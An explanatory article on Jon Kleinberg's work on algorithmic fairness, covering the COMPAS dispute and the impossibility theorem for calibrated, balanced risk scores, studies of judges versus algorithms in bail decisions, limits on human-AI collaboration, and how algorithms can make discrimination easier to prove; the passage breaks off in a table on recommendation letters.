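# Jon Kleinberg on algorithmic fairness, monoculture and human-AI decisions

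## Can a risk score be fair to two groups in every sense at once?

Jon Kleinberg is a computer scientist at Cornell University. He became known for studying networks, including a method for finding authoritative web pages from the links between them, and in 2006 he won the Nevanlinna Prize, a leading international award for the mathematics of computing. He has since also worked on algorithms that help judge people. His main co-authors in this work are the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan.

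The judgments are mostly screening decisions, in which someone chooses people from a pool, for example to hire, to admit to a university or to release before trial. These choices often depend on something nobody can observe yet, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. A risk score is an estimate of the probability that a person has, or will have, a particular property. The people who have it form the positive class and the others the negative class, whether or not the property is a good one, so a defendant who reoffends counts as a "positive". A group's base rate is the share of its members who belong to the positive class. Base rates often differ between men and women or between racial groups, which makes it harder for a score to be fair to both groups in every sense.

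### The COMPAS dispute

The problem became public in May 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts across the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It produces a score from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, employment and drug use, but not race. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica describes how its reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked public records for new arrests over the following two years.

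The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with such a score, was 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders with a lower score, was 28 percent for black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

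Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally predictive for both races. It also said the error figures had no practical use for people who work in criminal justice, presumably because a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reviewed the reply and stood by its findings. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the tool and attributed ProPublica's findings to faulty statistics. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed about 5,000 of the Broward cases in a Washington Post article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants reoffended, and the rates were about as close at every other score.

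*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 percent, when it should have been 36.2 percent, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. So both sides had their central facts right, at least as far as new arrests measure new crimes. It was still unclear whether a better tool could have satisfied them both.

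### Three conditions and a theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, answered this question for every possible scoring tool. In their model, each person has a set of recorded features, and the scorer cannot tell apart people whose features are identical. A scoring procedure sorts people into bins by their features, possibly with some randomness, and assigns each bin a score. The model generously gives the procedure the exact share of people with each set of features who belong to the positive class. Kleinberg and his coauthors then impose three conditions.

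- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who have a score of *p*, a share *p* belongs to the positive class. This must hold for every score and in each group separately.
- Balance for the negative class: members of the negative class have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: members of the positive class have the same average score in both groups.

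Calibration matters because a judge who sees the same score on a black and a white defendant would otherwise have a reason to treat them differently. Balance prevents people who will go on to behave in the same way from receiving different scores on average, depending on their group. Northpointe defended its scores as calibrated, while ProPublica objected to unequal false positive and false negative rates, which are a failure of balance when predictions are yes or no. Neither balance condition requires the two groups to have the same average score overall.

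The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only when the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Take a group of *N* people, *m* of whom are positives. In any one bin, calibration makes the number of positives equal to the score times the number of people, and that product is also the sum of the scores in the bin. Adding up the bins, the scores of the whole group sum to *m*. Now let *x* be the average score of the group's negatives and *y* the average score of its positives. There are *N* − *m* negatives and *m* positives, so

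(*N* − *m*)*x* + *my* = *m*.

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. One pair of numbers therefore has to solve two equations, one for each group. Writing *p* for the base rate *m*/*N*, each equation becomes

*x* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (1 − *y*),

which is a straight line with a slope that depends only on the base rate. Every such line passes through the point *x* = 0, *y* = 1. If the base rates differ, the slopes differ, and the two lines meet nowhere else. At that point negatives average 0 and positives average 1, and since no score can lie below 0 or above 1, every single person has exactly the right score. That is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the obstacle disappears. Giving everybody the base rate as their score then satisfies all three conditions, though it tells a judge nothing.

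In one example of the conflict, two groups have 100 members each, and a calibrated tool gives each person a score of 0.8 or 0.2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 50 (40 positives) | 20 (16 positives) |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 50 (10 positives) | 80 (16 positives) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.235 |
| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.50 |

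A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance in both groups, so it doesn't misstate the risk for either. Yet harmless people in group 1 are more likely to get the high score: 10 of 50 do, compared with 4 of 68 in group 2. This happens because more of group 1 is in the upper bin, and any bin with a score below 1 contains some harmless people.

The 2016 paper left open when one could keep calibration and just one kind of balance, for instance where one type of error does much more harm than the other. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) found that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error condition at a time, and that the result is no better than randomizing some of an existing tool's predictions. In the table above, for example, the average scores for positives are 0.68 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2. Suppose the scores already use all the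 available information, and someone wants to equalize these averages. Nothing can raise group 2's average, so group 1's scores have to get worse. The gap closes only when all 100 members of group 1 have the same score of 0.5.

### Human judges and yes-or-no predictions

The proof uses only headcounts and average scores, so replacing an algorithm with a judge who estimates each defendant's risk in her head does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect estimate of who is a carrier must be skewed for at least one sex, give healthy men and healthy women different average risks, or give male and female carriers different average risks.

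Kleinberg and his coauthors don't recommend which condition should give way, or try to establish which conditions any particular tool violates. They argue that, outside the two special cases, any set of scores is open to a reasonable charge of bias. Corbett-Davies and colleagues were more willing to take sides. They found it hard to call a rule equitable if a score of seven means different things for black and white defendants. But they also thought the unequal errors created an obligation to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring, which would make a mistaken high score less harmful to the person who receives it.

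Similar results appeared in the same year for tools that give a yes or a no in place of a probability. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and a yes-or-no version of calibration: of the people whom the tool flags, the same share in each group must be true positives. That share is the positive predictive value. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, restate Chouldechova's equation, which ties the quantities together within any one group:

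FPR = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value and *p* is again the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In ProPublica's figures, black defendants had a base rate of 51 percent and a false positive rate of 45 percent. Changing only their base rate to 39 percent, the rate for white defendants, lowers the false positive rate to 27 percent. So most of the disparity ProPublica reported would have appeared even if the tool had the same PPV and FNR for both groups. Kleinberg's theorem covers yes-or-no tools too, as procedures with two bins, but it also applies to the scores themselves, before anyone has chosen a cut-off.

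Also in 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro avoided the conflict by dropping calibration and requiring only equal false positive and false negative rates. Both requirements can be met whatever the base rates, and they gave methods for finding the most accurate rule that meets them. But a "yes" no longer means the same thing for both groups, because when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a flagged person is more likely to be a true positive in one group than in the other.

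### Is calibration the only real requirement?

Some philosophers accept the mathematics but deny that it describes a moral dilemma. If fairness doesn't require balance, an algorithm can violate balance without being unfair. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for this view with an imaginary case. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads by reading the labels.

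In room A, twelve people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, each room has ten heads among twenty people, so the base rates are equal. But the people whose coins land heads have an average label of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B, while those whose coins land tails average 0.31 and 0.48. If the algorithm predicts heads for labels above 0.5, the false positive rates are 30 and 40 percent and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent. Under the theorem, equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but an informative score may still fail two of them. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness from the literature, and the label-reading algorithm violates every one except calibration. It is hard to see how reading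 the labels could be unfair to anyone because of the room they are in, so Hedden infers that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

One clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary, and this one seems clear. It shows less about courts because, as Hedden points out, rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression behind them and no influence on which coin a person holds. He allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of some other unfairness, and that decisions can be unfair even when the predictions behind them are fair. He also doesn't think calibration is sufficient for fairness. His argument in favor of calibration is brief. When it fails, the same score is different evidence for different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*,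 reply that a failure of calibration is unfair in some contexts and not in others, so a verdict on one example does not carry over to the next.

A more damaging objection is that a calibrated score need not mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this is because people belong to many groups at once. She imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman who scores 8 out of 10 on a tool calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Of the white people who score 8, 80 percent turn out positive, as do 80 percent of the 20-year-olds. The figure is 67.5 percent for women and 70 percent for 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race does not determine which of these numbers is Emily's risk. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group one could define.

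COMPAS had this defect. Its defenders praised it because its scores meant the same thing across races, but ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of the women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. Hu's argument shows that somebody has to justify the choice of groups, and that an appeal to what scores "mean" cannot justify it, though calibration by race may still have value.

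Others still consider errors when judging fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. ProPublica's counts for COMPAS provide such evidence, with 805 false positives to 532 false negatives for black defendants, and 349 to 461 for white ones. But the ratio also changes with the base rate, so a difference may not show unequal care. In the example with two groups of 100, flagging everyone with a score of 0.8 produces 10 errors of each kind in group 1, and 4 false positives to 16 false negatives in group 2, although the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same.

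### How far a tolerance helps

A practitioner may find all this too strict, since nobody needs two error rates to agree to the last decimal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem for this situation. Let each of the three equalities fail by a small relative error ε. Then either the two base rates lie within *f*(ε) of each other, or the positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε), where

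*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

As ε shrinks to zero, so does *f*(ε), and the result reduces to the exact theorem. But the bound is loose at tolerances people might use in practice. For ε = 0.05, *f*(ε) is about 0.32, so the theorem rules out only cases in which the base rates differ by more than 32 percentage points and the average score of the positives in at least one group is below 0.68. For ε = 0.01, *f*(ε) is still about 0.1.

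The true constraint can be much tighter than the bound. If the base rates are 50 and 40 percent, and calibration and balance for the positive class hold exactly, then by the equation of the two lines the average scores of the negatives differ by (1 − *y*)/3. For that difference to be at most 0.05, the positives' average score must be at least 0.85, which requires a very accurate tool. Either special case helps because the formula multiplies the difference between base rates by the inaccuracy of the scores, so shrinking one makes the other matter less.

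For yes-or-no predictions, Bell and colleagues divided the possible error rates and predictive values into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's equation in both groups. If the three measures must be exactly equal across the groups, solutions exist only where the base rates are equal. If each measure may differ by up to five points, there are many solutions when the base rates differ by 10 points, and in some cases when they differ by 20. Solutions are most common when both base rates are near 50 percent.

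They also ran tests on real data about exams, loans, diabetes and employment, covering 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute. In 29 of them, some selection of people met all three requirements within a small margin, at a predictive value of up to 70 percent. Both the level of the base rates and the gap between them mattered. For long travel times to work, where base rates by race ran from 49 to 69 percent, a suitable selection could include anywhere from 5 to 55 percent of the people. No suitable selection existed for results in a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27 percent in the countryside and 9 percent in towns.

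These findings do not contradict the approximate theorem, whose bound excludes little below a gap of 32 points and so leaves plenty of room for solutions at 10 or 20. The comparison is rough because Kleinberg and colleagues measure tolerance as a relative error in average scores, while Bell and colleagues measure it in percentage points of error. The weakness of the newer result is that the computer program that picked the selections was given the true outcomes. The result proves that a suitable set of people exists, but Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model to pick out that set is a separate problem.

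For base rates like those in Broward County, 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, Chouldechova's equation permits a tool whose predictive values and error rates all differ by no more than five points between the groups. Such a tool could have predictive values of 65 and 60 percent, false negative rates of 50 and 45 percent, and false positive rates of about 28 and 23 percent. It would miss half of the black defendants who go on to reoffend, where COMPAS missed 28 percent. The equation does not establish whether anyone could build such a tool from the answers to a questionnaire, which is an empirical question.

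## Can an algorithm's predictions improve the decisions people make?

A risk score that fails one of these fairness conditions may still be better than the judgment it would replace. Bail decisions are a good way to test this. Police in the United States make over 10 million arrests a year, and soon after an arrest a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge must base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court.

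In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with the computer scientists Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec and the economist Jens Ludwig, studied these decisions using the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, to predict failure to appear from a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. They tested the predictions on defendants left out of the training data. The paper calls failure to appear "crime" in the New York data, so the reductions in crime it reports are mainly reductions in missed court dates.

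The judges' decisions differed most from the algorithm's predictions for the defendants with the highest predicted risk. Judges released 48.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 56.3 percent of those released then missed court, compared with 15.2 percent of all released defendants.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

These numbers alone don't prove that the judges made mistakes, since the judges may have known the risk and thought jail too harmful even for these defendants. It is also hard to tell whether the algorithm would do better, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the data contain outcomes only for people whom earlier decision-makers selected. A judge may also have jailed someone because of something in the courtroom that isn't in the records.

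Differences between judges help with both problems. Cases go to whichever judge is working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If stricter judges simply tolerated less risk, their extra detentions should come from the riskiest people whom the lenient judges released. The second fifth could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only 33.2 percent came from that group.

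This comparison covers only people whom the lenient judges released. Their behavior is on record, so we can calculate what would have changed if some of them had been jailed, without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. The extra detentions by the second fifth of judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Detaining the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent.

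The result could still be misleading if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous people, because their skill would then make the algorithm look better. In that case, the defendants they released should have behaved better than similar defendants released by stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues found no such difference.

### Re-ranking everyone

A court could use these predictions just to detain more people, for example by warning a judge who is about to release a high-risk defendant. To jail fewer people, it would have to re-rank all defendants, including those whom judges now detain. No one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so to estimate the effect of re-ranking, the researchers assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimate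 in the published version that re-ranking could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime.

The assumption fails if judges make good use of information missing from the records. Suppose they never release young defendants with gang tattoos. The young people they do release would then make the jailed ones look safer than they are. The working paper therefore includes a worst case, in which anyone the most lenient judges would detain is certain to miss court if released. The estimated reduction in missed court dates shrinks to 58 percent of its original size, and the reduction in jailing to 44 percent. The remaining improvement is still substantial, at either about 14 percent fewer missed dates or about 19 percent fewer people in jail.

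Judges may care about more than court attendance, but at their own release rate, ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have cut rearrests for violent crime by 15 percent. The effect on racial disparities depends on how the release rule is designed. Under the plain algorithm, 90.1 percent of the people in jail would be black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges. Another version stopped detaining black or Hispanic defendants once it had detained as many from that group as the judges did, and it kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. Other versions lowered the minority share of the jail population and still did better than the judges. The published abstract is correct that the gains can come with smaller racial disparities, but the rule has to be designed to reduce them.

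The pattern also holds outside New York. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, re-ranking defendants could reduce crime by 18.8 percent or jailing by 24.5 percent. "Crime" here means either a missed court date or a new arrest.

To find out why judges did so poorly, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. This model had no data on who missed court and less information about each defendant than the judge had. Yet jailing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of being jailed worked better than the judges' actual decisions, and produced roughly half the gain of the risk algorithm. Models of individual judges also did better than the judges themselves, so the advantage did not come only from averaging many opinions. Factors that moved judges away from their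 usual patterns, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's mood, seem to have made their decisions worse on average.

Some judges may have reasons that the study did not consider. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that counts a judge as mistaken only if no private information, and no preferences of a specified kind, could justify the judge's decisions. The preferences may depend on some recorded details, such as a defendant's race and age, but not on all of them, because then they could justify any decision. At least 20 percent of the New York judges failed the test.

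Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give more detail on the 25 busiest judges. The largest errors all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, because judges reacted too little to differences in risk. The test found no errors for defendants in between. This fits with Rambachan's finding that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes improves on current practice. Replacing the same judges in every case is less clearly a good idea. Under cautious assumptions, Rambachan and Ludwig found no improvement or even a loss for some values placed on the harm of jailing a person who would have come to court. All these data predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

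### When judges keep the last word

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated gains depend on judges following the algorithm, and say that only experiments could reveal the real effects. Courts that use risk tools usually let judges override them. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, where tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. The reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

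*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges' overrides correct the algorithm's mistakes in a large mid-Atlantic city. It compared the rate of missed court dates and new arrests under each judge with the rate the algorithm alone would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants. Matching the release rate keeps a judge from looking unskilled merely for being lenient. To deal with selective labels, this study also relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

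On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random choices. The remaining 10 percent outperformed both the algorithm and a model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than a model of theirs. So the finding from New York that judges' extra information acts as noise holds for most judges in this city, but not all.

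The two groups used the recorded information in much the same way. In a survey, however, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Banning overrides would deprive a court of its best judges' help, but allowing overrides freely would, on these numbers, lead to more misconduct overall. The skilled judges would be hard to identify by their background, since they resembled the others in demographics, politics and experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

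A recommendation can also change judges' decisions without giving them new information about the defendant. Kentucky's judges already received risk scores. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in cases near the cut-off. She attributes this to judges getting less of the blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation. Her finding can be consistent with the small effect on incarceration in Kentucky, because defendants who could have paid bail would have stayed out of jail anyway.

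An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), also found that black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who dealt with more black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A tool can therefore widen a racial gap even when it recommends the same thing for everyone with a given score.

Incentives can also lead judges to follow a tool more closely without improving results. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

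Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, blame the disappointing record of such tools on poor construction. Many developers ignore selective labels. Many also predict a single outcome for decisions that depend on several, such as sentencing, where remorse and culpability matter as well as the risk of reoffending. Developers often treat every override as a failure, although a judge may know something the tool does not. Regulation gives the people who build and buy these tools little reason to do better. Ludwig and Mullainathan worked on the bail study and helped to build a risk tool for New York City, so they have a stake in the view that better design would solve the problem. Still, their account explains why the simulated gains are weak evidence about the tools that courts already use, some of which are no more accurate than judges.

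### Combining two predictions

The usual hope is for complementarity, where a human and an algorithm together decide more accurately than either does alone. One obstacle is that people sometimes override the algorithm when they shouldn't. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) identified another obstacle that would remain even if people had no biases.

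In Peng and colleagues' model, two or more agents, human or machine, each give a calibrated probability that a case is positive. An agent working alone answers yes above 0.5 and no below. A collaboration rule is a fixed function that turns the agents' probabilities into one yes-or-no answer, for example by averaging them or by following the most confident agent, the one whose probability is furthest from 0.5. They call a rule reliable if it gets at least as many answers right as the least accurate agent on every possible set of cases.

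That is a weak requirement, but the theorem is that a reliable rule must in effect always follow the same agent. The only real exception is when another agent is certain, meaning it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

The 30 cases below show how the sensible rule of following the more confident agent can fail. The last three columns give the number of correct answers from each agent and from the rule.

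| Cases | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Positives | Agent 1 right | Agent 2 right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | | | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24 |

Both agents are calibrated. Agent 1, for instance, gives a probability of 0.8 in 15 cases, of which 12 are positive. But agent 2 gives 0.4 in five of those cases, and only two of the five are positive, so agent 1 is overconfident where the agents disagree. Siding with the more confident agent gets 24 cases right, one fewer than either agent alone. Averaging the two probabilities has the same result, because the average of 0.8 and 0.4 is above 0.5. Siding with the *less* confident agent in every disagreement would get 26 right, one more than either agent alone, and so achieve complementarity. That rule would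 fail in a different set of cases, and the probabilities alone are not enough to tell which set one has.

In the first 15 cases, the rule does as well as agent 1 and worse than agent 2, and in the other 15 the reverse is true, so it does worse than both over all 30. The proof works in a similar way. Any rule that doesn't always follow one agent must overrule each agent for some combination of probabilities. For each agent, Peng and colleagues construct a batch of cases in which the rule does worse than that agent and no better than the others. When the batches are combined, the rule does worse than every agent. Certainty is an exception because if every case that an agent gives a probability of 1 is positive, another agent's prediction can't change that.

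The theorem is about what can happen, so a given rule may still work well in most hospitals or courts. It also depends on measuring performance by counting right and wrong answers. If the agents report probabilities and the penalty is the squared error, averaging their probabilities is never worse than the worst agent. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which most studies of people working with AI did not find complementarity. Despite these limits, the theorem may help explain that result.

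Guarantees are possible when errors are independent. If jurors make independent errors and each is right more often than not, a majority vote is more accurate than any one juror. A judge and an algorithm that both rely on the same criminal record are unlikely to meet this condition. Guarantees are also possible with data on how the agents' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes, because such data can show when to trust which agent. The research on bail provides some of this data by showing that judges' errors occur at the extremes of risk and by identifying which judges' overrides help and which do harm. Selective labels make such data hard to collect, because no outcome is available when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released. Without such data, it is safer to let one party decide and have the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

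*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025), which Kleinberg co-wrote, shows that when a person hands over a task completely and doesn't review the result, the best AI may not be the most accurate one. In one example, an AI agent books flights. The right price is always $200 for a business trip, and either $130 or $70 for a personal trip, depending on a market trend. Only the traveler knows which kind of trip it is, and only the AI has access to the trend. If all the combinations are equally common, the AI with the smallest squared error pays $165 or $135, depending on the trend. The traveler does better on her own, paying $200 for business trips and $100 for personal ones, so she never uses it. An AI that pays $130 or $70 would get business trips wrong, but she can book those herself and leave the personal trips to the AI, so every price is right. Finding the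 best delegate is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), though there are efficient methods for some cases, such as when the person or the AI observes only a few features. A developer can also keep retraining the AI on the tasks that people hand over. In simulations this often worked well, but it did not always find the best design.

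## Do algorithms make discrimination easier or harder to prove?

US law forbids discrimination in hiring, lending and many other screening decisions, but a person who sues has to prove it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. They agree that reading an algorithm's code doesn't reveal what it will do. But an outsider can inspect the data it learned from and experiment with its behavior, and nobody can do either with a human mind.

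### What a plaintiff has to prove

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The Constitution and all civil rights laws forbid it, even when the employer has no prejudice. A firm that finds in its records that women leave sooner than men still may not rate women lower for that reason. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms a protected group without adequate justification. If a security company requires guards to run at a certain speed and few women can, the company has to show that the job requires that speed. Some civil rights statutes forbid disparate impact, but the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause does not.

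Proving disparate treatment often means proving a motive. People may lie about their motives or not know them. In one set of psychology experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet insisted that the others had made no difference.

Statistics can show that employers discriminate without proving that a particular employer discriminated against a particular applicant. Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent employers invented résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more calls for interviews. That result doesn't establish why any one applicant was rejected. In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), a black man challenged his death sentence using statistics about race and executions in Georgia, and the Supreme Court rejected the challenge because he hadn't proved discrimination in his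 own case. A single firm often has too little data to provide such proof. If it has hired ten people in five years and could have considered twenty qualifications, there are hardly any similar applicants to compare.

### The trainer and the screener

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms in a screening tool, the trainer and the screener. The trainer learns from past cases. People choose those cases, the outcome to predict and the facts the trainer may use as inputs. The trainer then produces the screener, which takes one applicant's details and returns a score. The screener may be too complicated to understand, but it follows mechanically from the choices people made for the trainer. A court can demand records of those choices, such as a data file or a line of code that names the outcome.

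A manager can say that she was looking for "good workers", but a hiring algorithm has to be trained to predict something specific, such as sales or punctuality. If a firm chose punctuality and this disadvantaged women, the firm might say that it values punctuality most. But if its performance reviews and promotions have always rewarded sales, its own records contradict that explanation.

### Where a gap comes from

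Suppose a screener gives men a higher average score than women. Let *f* be a person's true productivity, *g* the outcome that the firm chose to stand in for it, *h* the prediction of *g* that the recorded inputs allow, and *t* the score that the trained screener actually gives. Write *D* for the difference between the two groups' averages. Then

*D*(*t*) = *D*(*f*) + [*D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*)] + [*D*(*h*) − *D*(*g*)] + [*D*(*t*) − *D*(*h*)].

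The first term is the difference that exists outside the decision, for instance from unequal schooling. The three brackets give the contributions of the chosen outcome, the inputs and the training procedure. In an invented example, men lead by 2 points in true productivity, 5 in managers' ratings, 6 in the prediction of those ratings and 9 in the screener's scores. Of the 9-point gap, 2 points existed already, 3 come from using managers' ratings, 1 from the inputs and 3 from the training procedure.

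The equation holds by simple arithmetic, so the hard part is measuring its terms. Training is the easiest to check. Another party can train its own screener on the same data, and if it predicts much better than the firm's, the firm did a poor job, perhaps deliberately. Having too few inputs can also cause a gap. A firm that records which high school applicants attended, but not their grades, can't recognize someone who excelled at a bad school. Separating a biased outcome from a real difference is hardest, because nobody observes true productivity directly.

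A tool meant to predict crime usually has to predict arrests, which can be a biased measure of crime. If 20 percent of the people in each of two groups commit an offence, but the police arrest half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates are 10 and 5 percent. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will then rate the first group as twice as risky, even though both groups offend at the same rate. Checking its calibration against arrest records would reveal nothing wrong.

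*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by the economist Ashesh Rambachan with Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, describes an algorithm that was built to predict the wrong outcome. It affected the care of millions of US patients and was supposed to direct the sickest into a special program. But it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health, which created large racial disparities in enrollment.

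The same paper shows that biased past decisions need not produce a biased algorithm. If judges release black defendants only when the risk is very low, those released will miss court less often than released white defendants, and an algorithm will learn to rate black defendants more favorably. But selective labels can have the opposite effect. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only those who interviewed badly. The firm's records would then understate how well women in general would do.

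### Running the decision again

Anyone with access to the screener can change one fact about an applicant, such as the school she attended, and run it again to see whether the decision changes. Kleinberg said in an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (Horwich, 2022, *Social policy in the age of algorithms*) that this makes an algorithm a diagnostic as well as a tool. A manager can only guess what he would have done if the applicant had gone to another school. An investigator can also test the trainer by giving it simulated data in which black applicants are more productive. If the resulting screener still prefers white applicants, something is wrong with the trainer.

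Changing one fact at a time can miss discrimination. If the screener has no information about race, changing an applicant's race won't change her score, but her neighborhood may serve as a proxy for race. Comparing average scores across groups would reveal the harm, and the firm might then have to justify it as a business necessity. Algorithms help here too, because the effects of alternative versions can be measured. Suppose one version selects workers who are 1 percent more productive than those selected by another, but hires 10 percent fewer minority workers. A court still has to judge whether the gain is worth it, but it would rarely have these figures if human managers made the decisions.

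### When ignoring race repeats a bias

Removing race from the inputs can preserve a bias in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a college that uses recommendation letters from teachers who underrate one group. In the invented numbers below, each group has 50 strong and 50 weaker students, and teachers rate everyone in group B one point too low.

| Students | Letter rating | Actual college grades | Prediction without group | Prediction with group |
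|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong, group A | 9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 weaker, group A | 8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50 strong, group B | 8 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 50 weaker, group B | 7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

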